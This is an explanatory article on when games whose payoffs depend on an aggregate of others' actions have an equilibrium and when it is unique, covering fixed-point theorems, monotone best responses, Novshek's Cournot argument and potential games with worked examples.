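# Existence and uniqueness of equilibrium in games where payoffs depend on an aggregate of others' actions

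## What does it mean for a payoff to depend on an aggregate of others' actions?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do as well as on their own choice. In many of these situations, the result depends on the others' actions only through a single number, or aggregate, such as their total or average. A firm that sells the same good as its rivals has to forecast their combined output, because the price depends on the total, but how the rivals divide that output among themselves doesn't affect its profit. A pupil may compare her marks with her friends' average. A household deciding whether to take a new kind of loan may look at the share of its neighbours who have taken one. Economists use games of this form to study markets, pollution, public goods, crime, schooling and the spread of new products. To draw a prediction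 from such a game, they first have to know whether it has an equilibrium and whether it has only one.

### Players, actions and equilibrium

A game has players numbered 1 to n. Each player i picks an action a_i from the set of actions open to her, and all players choose at the same time. The action here is nearly always a number, such as units of output, hours of study, or 1 for adopting a product and 0 for declining it. The set often has natural limits. For example, *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) notes that a student can study between zero and twenty-four hours a day. The list of all players' choices, a = (a_1, ..., a_n), is the action profile. A payoff function gives each player a number for every possible profile, and a higher number means the player prefers the result.

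In general a payoff may depend on every entry of the profile separately. The games treated here have a simpler form:

U_i(a_i, N_i), where N_i = Φ_i(the actions of everyone except i).

The aggregator Φ_i turns the others' actions into a single number, player i's exposure index N_i. The notation follows *Who Matters to Whom?* (Tchuente, 2026), which also lets the payoff depend on the player's own characteristics. The subscript on U_i allows for these, so two people with the same exposure may still want different things. Who did what affects player i's payoff only through N_i. If a student responds to the mean of her two friends' study hours, then friends who study one hour and five hours affect her exactly as two friends who each study three hours would.

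A best response, b_i(N_i), is an action that maximises player i's payoff at exposure N_i. A Nash equilibrium, called an equilibrium here, is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only her own action. Unless stated otherwise, equilibria are in pure strategies, meaning that each player chooses one action rather than randomising.

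An equilibrium can also be described as a fixed point, an input that a map returns unchanged. The map f(x) = x/2 + 1 has the fixed point 2, because f(2) = 2. For a game, let T be the map that takes a profile, computes each player's exposure, and returns the list of best responses. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when it is a fixed point of T, so an equilibrium exists if T has a fixed point and is unique if T has only one. Mathematicians had proved theorems about fixed points before economists applied them to games.

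### A common total and a personal exposure

Suppose three firms produce 10, 20 and 30 units. The rivals' output is 50 for the smallest firm, 40 for the middle one and 30 for the largest. Each of these is the industry total of 60 minus the firm's own output, so each firm's profit is a function of its own output and the same industry total.

Reinhard Selten singled out this class of games in a 1970 monograph on the pricing of multi-product firms, *Preispolitik der Mehrproduktenunternehmung in der statischen Theorie*. Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, credit him with the name "aggregative". Cournot had analysed an early example, competition in quantities, in 1838. Cornes and Hartley also list private contributions to a public good, schemes for sharing a cost or a surplus, the use of open-access resources such as fisheries, and contests in which rivals spend money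 to win a prize. Every two-player game in which the players choose numbers also belongs to the class, because the total and one player's action determine the other's.

Bramoullé and Kranton study games on a network, such as a network of friends, in which the only other players whose actions affect a player's payoff are her neighbours, the people she is linked to. For example, four students in a line, each linked to the next, might study 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours. If each responds to the mean of her neighbours' hours, which is her exposure, the four exposures are 2, 2, 4 and 3. If the second student then studies one hour less and the fourth one hour more, the total stays at 12 but the first student's exposure drops from 2 to 1, so a common total can't replace the four separate exposures.

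A weight matrix G describes such a structure. Its entry g_ij is the weight of player j in player i's exposure, and when the exposure is an average, each row sums to one. In the line of four, the second student's row is (½, 0, ½, 0). Two players can give each other different weights. For example, the first student puts all her weight on the second, who puts only half of hers on the first.

It also matters whether neighbours' actions are added or averaged. A student with two friends who each study three hours has a mean exposure of 3 and a summed exposure of 6. With ten such friends, the mean is still 3 but the sum is 30. Ushchev and Zenou (2019), in *Social Norms in Networks*, call the two versions the local-average and local-aggregate models, and observe that theorists had mostly analysed sums while empirical researchers mostly estimated averages. If everyone has the same number of friends,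 the two measures differ only in units. If the number varies, summing, unlike averaging, gives more exposure to people with more friends.

If every player in a network game gives equal weight to every other player, player i's personal exposure is the mean of the others' actions, (A − a_i)/(n − 1), where A is the total of all actions. This exposure depends only on the common total and the player's own action, so the game is aggregative.

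### Complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements if a player's best response rises when others do more, and strategic substitutes if it falls. Economists usually cite *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) for these terms. The paper deals with firms that compete in more than one market. A firm's action in one market can change its costs in another, and so change how its competitors behave there. Whether an aggressive action is profitable depends on whether the firms' actions are strategic complements or substitutes.

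Bramoullé and Kranton show that many of these games fit a single linear rule, a_i = c_i + k × N_i, where a_i is the player's action, c_i is the action she would take without any social influence, and N_i is a weighted sum of her neighbours' actions. Actions are complements if k is positive, as with study effort among classmates, and substitutes if k is negative, as when neighbours provide a local public good and each provides less if the others provide more. If players can only choose between two actions, such as adopting a technology or not, the rule becomes a threshold, where with complements a player adopts once enough of her neighbours have.

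The labels describe how a player responds to others' actions, not whether those actions make her better off. When neighbours provide more of a public good, a player is better off and contributes less. A person who dislikes standing out may raise her own action when her friends raise theirs, yet be worse off as a result.

Some games fit neither label. In a simple contest for a prize worth 1, a player who spends a_i while her rivals together spend N_i wins with probability a_i/(a_i + N_i). When N_i is between 0 and 1, her best response is √N_i − N_i, which rises with her rivals' spending until N_i reaches 0.25 and then falls. It is 0.16 when they spend 0.04, 0.25 when they spend 0.25, and 0.16 again when they spend 0.64. Cornes and Hartley point to the same rise and fall in open-access resource games and in some models of competing firms.

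### Five ways to aggregate

Five aggregators recur in the literature. The last column gives the exposure of someone whose three equally weighted peers choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Aggregator | Formula for N_i | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ a_j over the others, or over neighbours | 1.2 |
| Mean | Σ g_ij a_j, with weights that add up to one | 0.4 |
| CES norm | (Σ g_ij a_j^β)^(1/β) | 0.455 at β = 2 |
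| Smooth maximum | (1/κ) log Σ g_ij exp(κ a_j), with κ > 0 | 0.593 at κ = 10 |
| Quantile | the level that separates the lowest share q of peers from the rest | 0.3 at q = ½ (the median) |

The mean is the standard choice in empirical work, where the "linear-in-means" model makes each person's outcome a linear function of her peers' average. The CES (constant elasticity of substitution) norm equals the mean when β = 1. It approaches the highest action among the peers as β grows, and the lowest as β falls towards minus infinity. In *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024) estimate β from data on American teenagers. The smooth maximum puts extra weight on the most active peers, and more so the larger κ is. A quantile depends on rank, so if the top peer in the table went from 0.7 to 7, the mean would rise to 2.5 but the median would stay at 0.3. In *Quantile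 Peer Effect Models* (2025), the payoff depends on several quantiles of friends' effort, each with its own strength.

### An example with three people

Three people each choose a number, say the share of an evening to spend on a joint project. Left alone they would choose 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Call these ideal points c_1, c_2 and c_3. Each also dislikes departing from the mean of the other two, and the two concerns weigh equally:

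U_i = −½(a_i − c_i)² − ½(a_i − N_i)².

This is the conformity payoff of Ushchev and Zenou, up to a constant, with their taste for conformity θ set to 1. To find the best response, set the derivative with respect to a_i to zero: −(a_i − c_i) − (a_i − N_i) = 0, which gives

a_i = 0.5 × c_i + 0.5 × N_i.

For a general θ the weight on the others' mean is θ/(1 + θ), so a stronger taste for conformity pushes it towards one.

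Since everyone is linked to everyone else, N_i = (A − a_i)/2. Substituting this into the best response and collecting terms gives a_i = 0.4 × c_i + 0.2 × A. Adding the three equations gives A = 0.48 + 0.6 × A, and the only solution is A = 1.2. The actions are then 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48. Any equilibrium must satisfy these equations, so the game has no other equilibrium.

The profile is a fixed point, as one can check person by person:

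| Person | Ideal point | Mean of the other two | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | (0.40 + 0.48)/2 = 0.44 | 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (0.32 + 0.48)/2 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | (0.32 + 0.40)/2 = 0.36 | 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 |

In equilibrium, person 1's payoff is −0.0144. It would fall to −0.0288 if she chose either her ideal point of 0.2 or the others' mean of 0.44. The three ideal points are not an equilibrium. If everyone chose their own, person 1 would face a mean of 0.5 and want 0.35, and person 3 would face a mean of 0.3 and want 0.45.

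A different motive can produce the same equilibrium. Suppose the three have no wish to conform, but each finds effort more rewarding when the others put in more, with payoff c_i a_i − a_i² + a_i N_i. The derivative is now c_i − 2a_i + N_i, so the best response is again half the ideal point plus half the exposure, and the equilibrium is again 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48. Boucher and colleagues call the two motives conformism and spillovers, and their model allows a mixture. Under conformism, extra effort by person 3 hurts person 1, whose effort is below the mean of the others, while under spillovers it helps her. Existence and uniqueness depend on payoffs only through the best responses, so the motive can be ignored for those questions.

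### Why existence and uniqueness matter

Small changes to the example can remove either property. If each person responds to the sum of the others' actions, with a_i = c_i + 0.5 × (sum of the other two) and no upper limit on actions, adding the three equations gives A = 1.2 + A, which has no solution. Whatever the three do, at least one of them wants to act differently, so there is no equilibrium to use as a prediction. Capping each action at 1 would restore an equilibrium, with all three choosing 1.

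Suppose the aggregate is again the mean and the three care only about matching it, so that a_i = N_i. Any profile in which all choose the same number is then an equilibrium, whether that number is 0.1, 0.9, or anything between. The theory predicts that they will choose the same number, but not which one. To forecast the effect of a subsidy, for instance, a researcher would have to add a rule that picks one level before the subsidy and one after it, and the forecast could depend more on that rule than on the subsidy.

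Cornes and Hartley seek conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium because uniqueness sharpens a model's predictions, makes them easier to refute, and spares the modeller from explaining how players coordinate on one equilibrium among many. Selten worked on the harder case of multiple equilibria. His notion of subgame perfection, introduced in 1965, discards equilibria that make no economic sense, according to Econlib. In 1988 he and John Harsanyi published a book on choosing among equilibria, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*.

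*When the Norm is Wrong* (2026) studies microfinance adoption in villages, with a CES norm as the exposure. It proves that the equilibrium is unique under certain conditions, but at the estimated values one of those conditions fails for some households with very many links. The researchers therefore checked directly by iterating the best-response map from adoption probabilities of zero and then from probabilities of one. For the pooled sample, the two runs agreed to within one part in ten billion, but when the researchers partitioned the villages, this result no longer held for every segment.

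## Why does an equilibrium exist when payoffs are concave in one's own action?

For games in which payoffs depend on an exposure index, Tchuente proves that at least one equilibrium exists under four conditions:

- Each player's action set is nonempty, compact and convex. When actions are numbers, this means a closed interval with both endpoints included, such as 0 to 24 hours.
- The aggregator Φ_i is continuous, so a small change in the others' actions causes only a small change in player i's exposure.
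- The payoff U_i(a_i, N_i) is continuous in the action and the exposure together.
- At any fixed exposure, the payoff is concave in the player's own action. If she takes a weighted average of two actions, her payoff is at least the same weighted average of the two payoffs.

The three-person conformity game meets all four conditions. Its actions are shares between 0 and 1, the mean is continuous, and each payoff is concave in the player's own action because its second derivative in that action is −2 everywhere. The aggregator leaves out player i's own action, so she can't change her exposure by changing her action, and it is enough to check concavity with N_i held fixed.

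### The proof, step by step

Suppose two players each choose an action a_i from 0 to 1, and each player's exposure N_i is the other's action. Player 1's payoff is a_1 × (N_1 − ½) and player 2's is a_2 × (½ − N_2). Each payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in the player's own action.

The proof begins with Weierstrass's theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval reaches a maximum. Every player therefore has at least one best response to any exposure. If the interval did not include its endpoints, a best response might not exist. For example, a player who wants the largest number below 1 has no best choice, because there is always a larger number still below 1.

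If two actions both yield the highest possible payoff, concavity implies that every action between them yields at least as much, so those actions are best responses too. The best responses therefore form either a single point or an unbroken interval. For example, Player 1's only best response is 0 when N_1 is below ½ and 1 when N_1 is above ½. At exactly ½, her payoff is zero whatever she does, so every action from 0 to 1 is a best response.

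Next, Berge's maximum theorem rules out gaps in the best responses as the exposure changes. Suppose a sequence of exposures approaches N, and a sequence of best responses to them approaches a. Each best response gives a payoff at least as high as any alternative x at the same exposure. Because payoffs are continuous, this inequality also holds in the limit, so a is a best response to N. The best-response map therefore has a closed graph, which on a compact set means that it is upper hemicontinuous. The set of best responses may still widen suddenly, as player 1's does at ½, but her graph runs along 0, rises vertically at ½ and continues along 1 without a break. Since the aggregator is also continuous, the graph is closed when best responses are plotted against the others' actions instead of the exposure.

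Let T(a) be the set of all profiles in which every player's action is a best response to the profile a. Kakutani's theorem is about maps like T that assign a set to each point. If such a map takes a nonempty, compact, convex set into itself, its values are nonempty and convex, and its graph is closed, then some point a* belongs to its own image T(a*). That profile is an equilibrium, which in the two-player example is (½, ½). If player 2 chose more than ½, player 1 would choose 1, and player 2 would then want 0. A choice below ½ is ruled out in the same way.

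### Brouwer's theorem as the single-valued case

If payoffs are strictly concave, each player has exactly one best response to each exposure, and T is an ordinary continuous function. Kakutani's theorem then reduces to Brouwer's, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function from a nonempty, compact, convex set to itself.

The proof is short in one dimension. Let f be a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. The difference f(x) − x is at least zero at 0 and at most zero at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in the interval. This proves that an equilibrium exists when the players are identical, their common best-response function is f, and each player's exposure is x whenever all the others choose x, as with a mean or a maximum. Where f(x) = x, each player's best response to the others choosing x is also x, so everyone choosing x is an equilibrium.

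When players differ, we need the theorem in more dimensions. For two dimensions, we describe each point of a triangle by three non-negative coordinates that sum to one, and suppose that a continuous function from the triangle to itself moves every point. The coordinates still sum to one after the move, so at least one of them has fallen. We label each point with the first coordinate that falls, and cut the triangle into small triangles. A coordinate that is zero can't fall, so no point on an edge is labelled with the coordinate that is zero along that edge. Sperner's lemma then guarantees that some small triangle has all three labels at its corners. As the cuts get finer, some sequence of these triangles shrinks to a point where, by continuity, no coordinate rises. Since the sum is fixed, none falls either, so the function doesn't move this point, which contradicts the supposition. The argument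 extends to any finite number of dimensions, and to boxes of action profiles, because a box can be continuously deformed into the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

Kakutani's theorem can be derived from Brouwer's by dividing the space of profiles into small cells of this shape, picking one best response at each corner, and filling in the values between corners by weighted averages. This gives a continuous function, so it has a fixed point, which is a weighted average of best responses to nearby profiles. As the cells shrink, the limits of these best responses are best responses to the limiting profile because the graph is closed, and their weighted average is also a best response because the set of best responses is convex. Without concave payoffs, this last step can fail. For example, a player might be indifferent between 0 and 1 but like ½ less, and proving existence then requires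 another argument.

### Nash, Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg

John von Neumann proved a result in 1937 for a model of economic growth that Shizuo Kakutani recast as a fixed-point theorem in 1941. According to Debreu (1975), Kakutani's theorem became the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics, and John Nash was the first to apply it to a social equilibrium.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered players who have finitely many options and may randomise among them. A player's expected payoff is then linear in her own probabilities, and therefore concave. Nash observed that the best replies to any profile form a convex set and that the best-reply correspondence has a closed graph. He then applied Kakutani's theorem, an idea he credited to David Gale, to prove that an equilibrium exists.

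Nash published another proof in 1951 that needs only Brouwer's theorem, and lecture slides from Columbia University set it out. The proof uses a rule that takes any profile of probabilities, adds to each option's probability the amount, if any, by which that option would beat the player's current expected payoff, and then rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. This rule is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, at least one option each player uses does no better than her expected payoff, so the rule adds nothing to its probability. Rescaling would then shrink that probability if the rule added anything to her other options, but probabilities don't change at a fixed point, so those additions must be zero too. No option therefore beats any player's expected payoff, and the fixed point is an equilibrium.

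Gerard Debreu's theorem of 1952, republished as *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, 2013), allows the other players' actions to affect which actions a player can choose, as well as her payoff. For example, if boats share a catch limit of 60 tonnes and all but one take 50 in total, the remaining boat can take at most 10. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used the theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

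*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends Kakutani's result to infinite-dimensional spaces by approximating them with finite-dimensional ones. Such spaces arise when players randomise over a continuum of actions. Park (2011) recounts in *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* that Ky Fan made the same extension in 1952, and in 1966 gave a version of Nash's theorem that replaces concavity with quasi-concavity. A quasi-concave payoff may flatten out or have a bell shape, but it never dips between two higher levels. This weaker condition is enough because the proof uses concavity only to show that each player's best responses form a convex set.

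Textbooks now often combine these results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* includes an exercise to prove the "Debreu-Fan-Glicksburg Theorem", under which a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if action sets are nonempty, compact and convex and payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in the player's own action. Tchuente's theorem is a special case, since a continuous payoff applied to a continuous aggregator is continuous in the whole action profile. Tchuente's version is useful because a researcher can check the payoff and the aggregator separately, and change one without rechecking the other.

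### Two games without an equilibrium

Suppose actions can be any non-negative number and each player's best response is a_i = 1 + 1.2N_i, where N_i is the mean of the others' actions. The payoff −½(a_i − 1 − 1.2N_i)² produces this rule and is continuous and concave in a_i, but the game has no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the player with the lowest action, m, would face a mean of at least m, so m would have to be at least 1 + 1.2m. This requires m ≤ −5, but actions can't be negative. If all players start at 0 and repeatedly best-respond, their actions rise to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on without limit.

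With an upper limit of 10, an equilibrium exists in which everyone chooses 10, though each would prefer 13. With a limit of 24, everyone chooses 24. The prediction therefore depends entirely on the limit, and it's only as good as the reason for choosing that limit. The number of hours in a day is a better reason than the modeller's convenience. An equilibrium can also exist without a limit. If the coefficient were 0.5 instead of 1.2, everyone choosing 2 would be an equilibrium with any limit above 2 or with none.

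The other failure comes from a discontinuous aggregator. Two players choose numbers from 0 to 1, and each player i receives a signal N_i that equals 1 if the other's action is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Player 1 wants to copy the signal, with payoff −(a_1 − N_1)², and player 2 wants to do the opposite, with payoff −(a_2 − 1 + N_2)². Their best responses are always 0 or 1. If player 1 chooses 1, player 2 chooses 0, and player 1 then wants 0. If player 1 chooses 0, player 2 chooses 1, and player 1 then wants 1, so no equilibrium exists.

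If each player instead sees the other's action itself, the conditions for an equilibrium are a_1 = a_2 and a_2 = 1 − a_1, so both choose ½. A much steeper signal, rising linearly from 0 at 0.495 to 1 at 0.505, also gives an equilibrium at (½, ½), because existence requires continuity but doesn't limit steepness.

Some games that do not satisfy the theorem's conditions still have an equilibrium. In the contest for a prize worth 1, a player whose rivals spend nothing wins for certain by spending any positive amount. The player's payoff therefore jumps at zero, and there is no best reply because there is no smallest positive amount. With two players, the contest still has an equilibrium in which each spends 0.25.

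### Why the shape of the aggregator hardly matters

The theorem requires only that the aggregator be continuous. It may be curved, fall when others do more, and differ from one player to the next. Means, sums, maxima and smooth maxima all qualify, as does the CES norm on an interval of positive actions. A count of the friends who study more than three hours doesn't qualify, because it jumps when a friend's study time passes three hours.

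In the three-person game, where each action is half the ideal point plus half the exposure, replacing the mean with the lowest or the highest of the other two actions changes the equilibrium but doesn't remove it:

| Exposure | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the other two | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.433 |
| Mean of the other two | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| Highest of the other two | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.533 |

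Peers' actions can have more than one median. Tchuente defines a median as any value that minimises the total weighted distance to the peers' actions. With two peers at 0.2 and 0.8, each with a weight of ½, every value from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a weighted total of 0.3, so all of them are medians. In equilibrium, each player best responds to some median of her peers' actions. Tchuente shows that the set of medians is convex and varies without gaps, and concludes that Kakutani's theorem applies.

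That conclusion needs one more step, which Tchuente's proof omits. A player's possible actions now include the best responses to every exposure in the set, and a union of convex sets need not be convex. When actions are numbers, however, the union is an interval. Suppose it did not contain some number m between two of its members. Each exposure's best responses would then lie entirely below m or entirely above it. Somewhere along the interval of exposures they would switch sides, and at the switching point there would be best responses on both sides of m, because the graph is closed. By concavity, m would also be a best response, which contradicts the assumption.

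The same reasoning fails if an action consists of two numbers. Suppose a player's best response to exposure N is the pair (N, N²). As N runs from 0 to 1, the best responses trace a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which isn't convex because it misses the midpoint (½, ½). An equilibrium still exists. Park gives a fixed-point theorem for chains of set-valued maps that requires each map, but not the chain as a whole, to have suitable values, such as convex sets. Kakutani's theorem also applies if we treat actions and exposures together, using the map that takes a pair (a, N) to the best responses to N and the possible exposures at a. Both sets are convex, so the map has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

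A fixed rule for ties, such as always taking the lowest median, avoids the issue because the lowest median is a continuous function of the peers' actions. Leaving ties open can add equilibria. In the three-person game, the lowest, mean and highest of two actions are all medians, so all three rows of the table are equilibria when people follow the median.

### How many equilibria, and where?

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there can be more than one. Suppose several people each choose a number from 0 to 1 and want it to match 3N² − 2N³, where N is the mean of the others' actions. Their payoffs are continuous and concave in their own actions, yet everyone choosing 0, everyone choosing ½ and everyone choosing 1 are all equilibria.

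The proof also doesn't provide a way to find an equilibrium. A natural method is to let everyone respond repeatedly to the others' last actions. If the copier and the opposer do this in the continuous version of their game, starting from (1, 1), they move to (1, 0), then (0, 0), then (0, 1), and then back to (1, 1). They repeat this cycle forever and never reach the equilibrium at (½, ½).

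## Can an equilibrium exist without concave payoffs or with yes-or-no actions?

The two-player game with payoffs a_1 × (N_1 − ½) and a_2 × (½ − N_2) has only one equilibrium, (½, ½), which disappears if the players can choose only 0 or 1. Player 1 then wants to copy player 2, while player 2 wants to do the opposite of player 1. Nash's theorem still gives an equilibrium in which both randomise, but randomising is an awkward way to describe households that have either taken a loan or not.

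The proof from Kakutani's theorem fails with yes-or-no actions because the set {0, 1} has a gap. A fixed cost can leave a similar gap in a firm's best responses even when actions are continuous. Many games of both kinds still have equilibria, but the proofs must rely on a property other than concavity, such as the direction in which best responses move as the aggregate changes.

### Best responses that rise with exposure

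Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that an increasing map has a fixed point even if it jumps. In games, the theorem applies to a map T from action profiles to action profiles. T is increasing if raising some players' actions, while lowering none, never lowers any player's action in the resulting profile. Each player's possible actions must form a closed and bounded set of numbers, which may have gaps.

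For the proof, call a profile "rising" if T maps it to a profile at least as high. The lowest profile is rising, because T can't map it to anything lower. Let z be the profile that gives each player the least upper bound of her actions across all rising profiles. Any rising profile a satisfies a ≤ T(a) ≤ T(z), so T(z) is at least as high as every rising profile, and therefore z ≤ T(z). Applying T to both sides gives T(z) ≤ T(T(z)), so T(z) is itself rising and can't exceed z. Hence T(z) = z. Every fixed point is rising, so z is the greatest fixed point. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives a least fixed point.

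Best responses rise with exposure if the gain from choosing a higher action grows with exposure. For example, a student who prefers studying five hours to three when her friends average two will then also prefer five to three when they average four. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, survey the theory that grew from this condition and point out that it needs neither quasi-concave nor smooth payoffs. The aggregator must rise with the others' actions but needn't be continuous, so it can be a count of the friends who study more than three hours. Kakutani's theorem can't handle such a count.

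Suppose five neighbours decide whether to adopt a product, and each adopts if the number of others who adopt reaches her threshold. The thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5. If nobody has adopted at the start, person 1 adopts and then person 2 does. Nobody else follows, because persons 3 and 4 need three adopters and person 5 needs five. If everyone has adopted at the start, person 5 drops out because she has only four neighbours, and the other four stay. The least equilibrium has two adopters and the greatest has four.

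The climb can't go above any equilibrium e. The lowest profile is at or below e, so its image under T is at or below T(e), which is e, and the same holds at every later step. With finitely many actions, the climb eventually stops at the least equilibrium. With a continuum of actions, it converges to the least equilibrium if payoffs are continuous. If the climb from the bottom and the descent from the top lead to the same profile, that profile is the only equilibrium, so a researcher can check uniqueness by computing both.

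A stronger incentive to act never lowers the least or the greatest equilibrium. For example, suppose a discount reduces person 3's threshold from 3 to 2. She then adopts after person 2. With three adopters, person 4 joins too, and four people adopting becomes the only equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos also report that if each player benefits when others do more, everyone likes the greatest equilibrium best and the least equilibrium worst. When players are identical, they all choose the same action within each of these two equilibria.

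### Best responses that fall

Tarski's theorem has no counterpart for decreasing maps. For example, the map that swaps 0 and 1 is decreasing and has no fixed point. With two players, though, reversing the order of one player's actions makes both best responses increasing, so Tarski's theorem applies. Suppose two firms share a market and each produces less when the other produces more. If we measure firm 2's action by how much it holds back, then firm 1 produces more when firm 2 holds back more, and firm 2 holds back more when firm 1 produces more.

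The relabelling fails with three firms. Reversing firm 3's action makes it a complement to the actions of firms 1 and 2, but those two actions remain substitutes for each other. Reversing a different set of actions doesn't help, because however we divide three firms into reversed and unreversed, at least two fall into the same group, and their actions remain substitutes.

Some three-player games with falling best responses have no equilibrium, so the difficulty is not only one of method. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1. Player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, player 2 the opposite of player 3, and player 3 the opposite of player 1. If player 1 chooses 1, player 3 must choose 0 and player 2 must then choose 1, so player 1 wants 0. Starting from 0 leads to the same contradiction. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, uses a version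 of this game to show that falling best responses alone don't guarantee an equilibrium.

Suppose instead that each of the three players watches both of the others and acts only if neither of them does. If player 1 acts and the others don't, no player wants to switch. Each player's best response is again decreasing, but now it depends on the total of the others' actions.

### Novshek's argument for a common total

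*On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (Novshek, 1984), a working paper published as an article in 1985, shows that competing firms have an equilibrium under the following assumptions, even if their payoffs are not concave. The firms sell the same good at a price P(Q), where Q is their total output. The price falls as Q rises and reaches zero at some finite output. Costs may differ between firms and may include fixed costs, but they must never fall as output rises, and each firm must have a best response. The main assumption is P′(Q) + Q × P″(Q) ≤ 0, which means that an extra unit adds less to a firm's revenue when its rivals produce more. Any straight or outward-bowed demand curve satisfies it.

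For example, suppose three firms face the price 12 − Q, and each pays 12.25 to open a plant and nothing per unit after that. If a firm's rivals produce Y in total, its best output with an open plant is (12 − Y)/2, and its revenue is the square of that number. Opening is profitable if Y is below 5. At Y = 5, the firm is indifferent between producing 0 and producing 3.5, and would lose money at any output in between.

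For each total output Q, Novshek looks for a firm's backward replies, the outputs q that are best responses when the other firms produce Q − q. In the example, 0 is a backward reply if Q is at least 5, and 12 − Q is one if Q is between 6 and 8.5. The market is in equilibrium at Q if the firms have backward replies that add up to Q. Backward replies can also be used to test for uniqueness.

The search starts at Q = 12, where the price is zero. All backward replies are 0 there, so their sum is below Q. Nothing changes as Q falls until Q = 8.5, where the reply 3.5 appears. The firms then jump to it one at a time, as long as the sum does not exceed Q. Firms 1 and 2 jump, which brings the sum to 7. Firm 3 stays at 0 because its jump would bring the sum to 10.5. As Q falls further, firms 1 and 2 raise their replies to 12 − Q each, and at Q = 8 their outputs of 4 each add up to Q. Firm 3 could earn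 at most 4 in revenue against rivals who produce 8, so it doesn't open. The three firms are identical, but in no equilibrium do they all choose the same output. If each produced 3, each would face 6 units from its rivals and prefer to close.

This search can get stuck if one firm's backward reply disappears as Q falls. That can happen only if, over some range, the firm cuts its output by more than one unit for every unit its rivals add, so that its backward reply rises with Q. Novshek then raises Q again, moving the stuck firm along this rising range and the other firms back along their earlier paths. The sum of the replies starts below Q and ends above it. Because the other firms' replies only jump downwards on the way back, the sum can't jump from below Q to above it, so it must equal Q somewhere.

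Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, admires Novshek's construction but doubts that the text amounts to a rigorous proof. He had already repaired the proof in 1994, in a form that also covers discrete actions. As Vives and Vravosinos state the result, an equilibrium exists in any game where actions are numbers, each player's payoff depends on their own action and the total, and best responses have a closed graph and fall as the others' total rises. The theorem therefore covers public goods and shared resources as well as firms, provided each player does less when the others do more.

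If the condition on revenue fails at an output that some firm might choose, Novshek can construct a set of firms with no equilibrium. He also describes a market with two firms, each with a constant cost per unit, in which the price falls to about 1, barely changes until total output reaches 5.26, and then collapses. When firm 1 produces nothing, firm 2 produces about 0.52. Firm 1 then wants to produce 0.19. That output lowers the price anyway, so firm 2 gives up on a high price and expands to 5.08, and firm 1 then wants to produce nothing again.

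### Potentials

Another way to prove existence is to find a potential, a function of the action profile that rises whenever a player improves her own payoff by changing her action. If there are finitely many profiles, one of them has the highest potential. No player can gain by changing her action alone at that profile, so it is an equilibrium. Players who keep making improving moves, one at a time, also end at an equilibrium, because the potential rises with every move, so they can never return to an earlier profile.

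Robert Rosenthal found such a function in 1973 for congestion games, in which players choose among resources and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and road B, which always takes 25 minutes. For each road, the function adds up the travel time with one driver, with two, and so on up to the actual number, then adds the two totals. With two drivers on A and one on B, it equals (10 + 20) + 25 = 55.

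| Drivers on A | Time on A | Rosenthal's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 |

If one driver is on A and another switches to it from B, her time falls from 25 to 20 minutes, and the sum also falls by 5. The two changes are equal for any switch, because a driver who joins a road adds her own travel time there to the sum. Drivers want shorter times, so we look for the minimum of the sum instead of the maximum. The sum is lowest with two drivers on A, and then no driver wants to switch.

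The game with three players who each act only if nobody else does also has a potential, which is half the number who act minus the number of pairs in which both act. It equals 0, ½, 0 and −1½ when zero, one, two and three players act, so it is highest when exactly one does. The ring has no potential, because a potential would have to rise with every improving move, yet from (1, 1, 0), best responses by players 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 and 2, in that order, lead back to (1, 1, 0).

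Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, use a weaker notion, the pseudo-potential. This is a function for which any action that maximises it, given the others' actions, is a best response. A profile that maximises it is therefore an equilibrium. They show that games with aggregation have a pseudo-potential under either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, even if the action sets have gaps, as when firms can only produce whole units.

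The construction is easiest to see when best responses fall smoothly with the others' total. Let h_i(x) be the total at which x is player i's best response. The function is the sum of the areas under each h_i from 0 to a_i, minus the product a_i × a_j for every pair of players. As player i raises her action, the function changes at the rate h_i(a_i) minus the others' total, so it rises until she reaches her best response and falls beyond it. For complements, where best responses rise with the others' total, reversing both signs gives a function with the same property.

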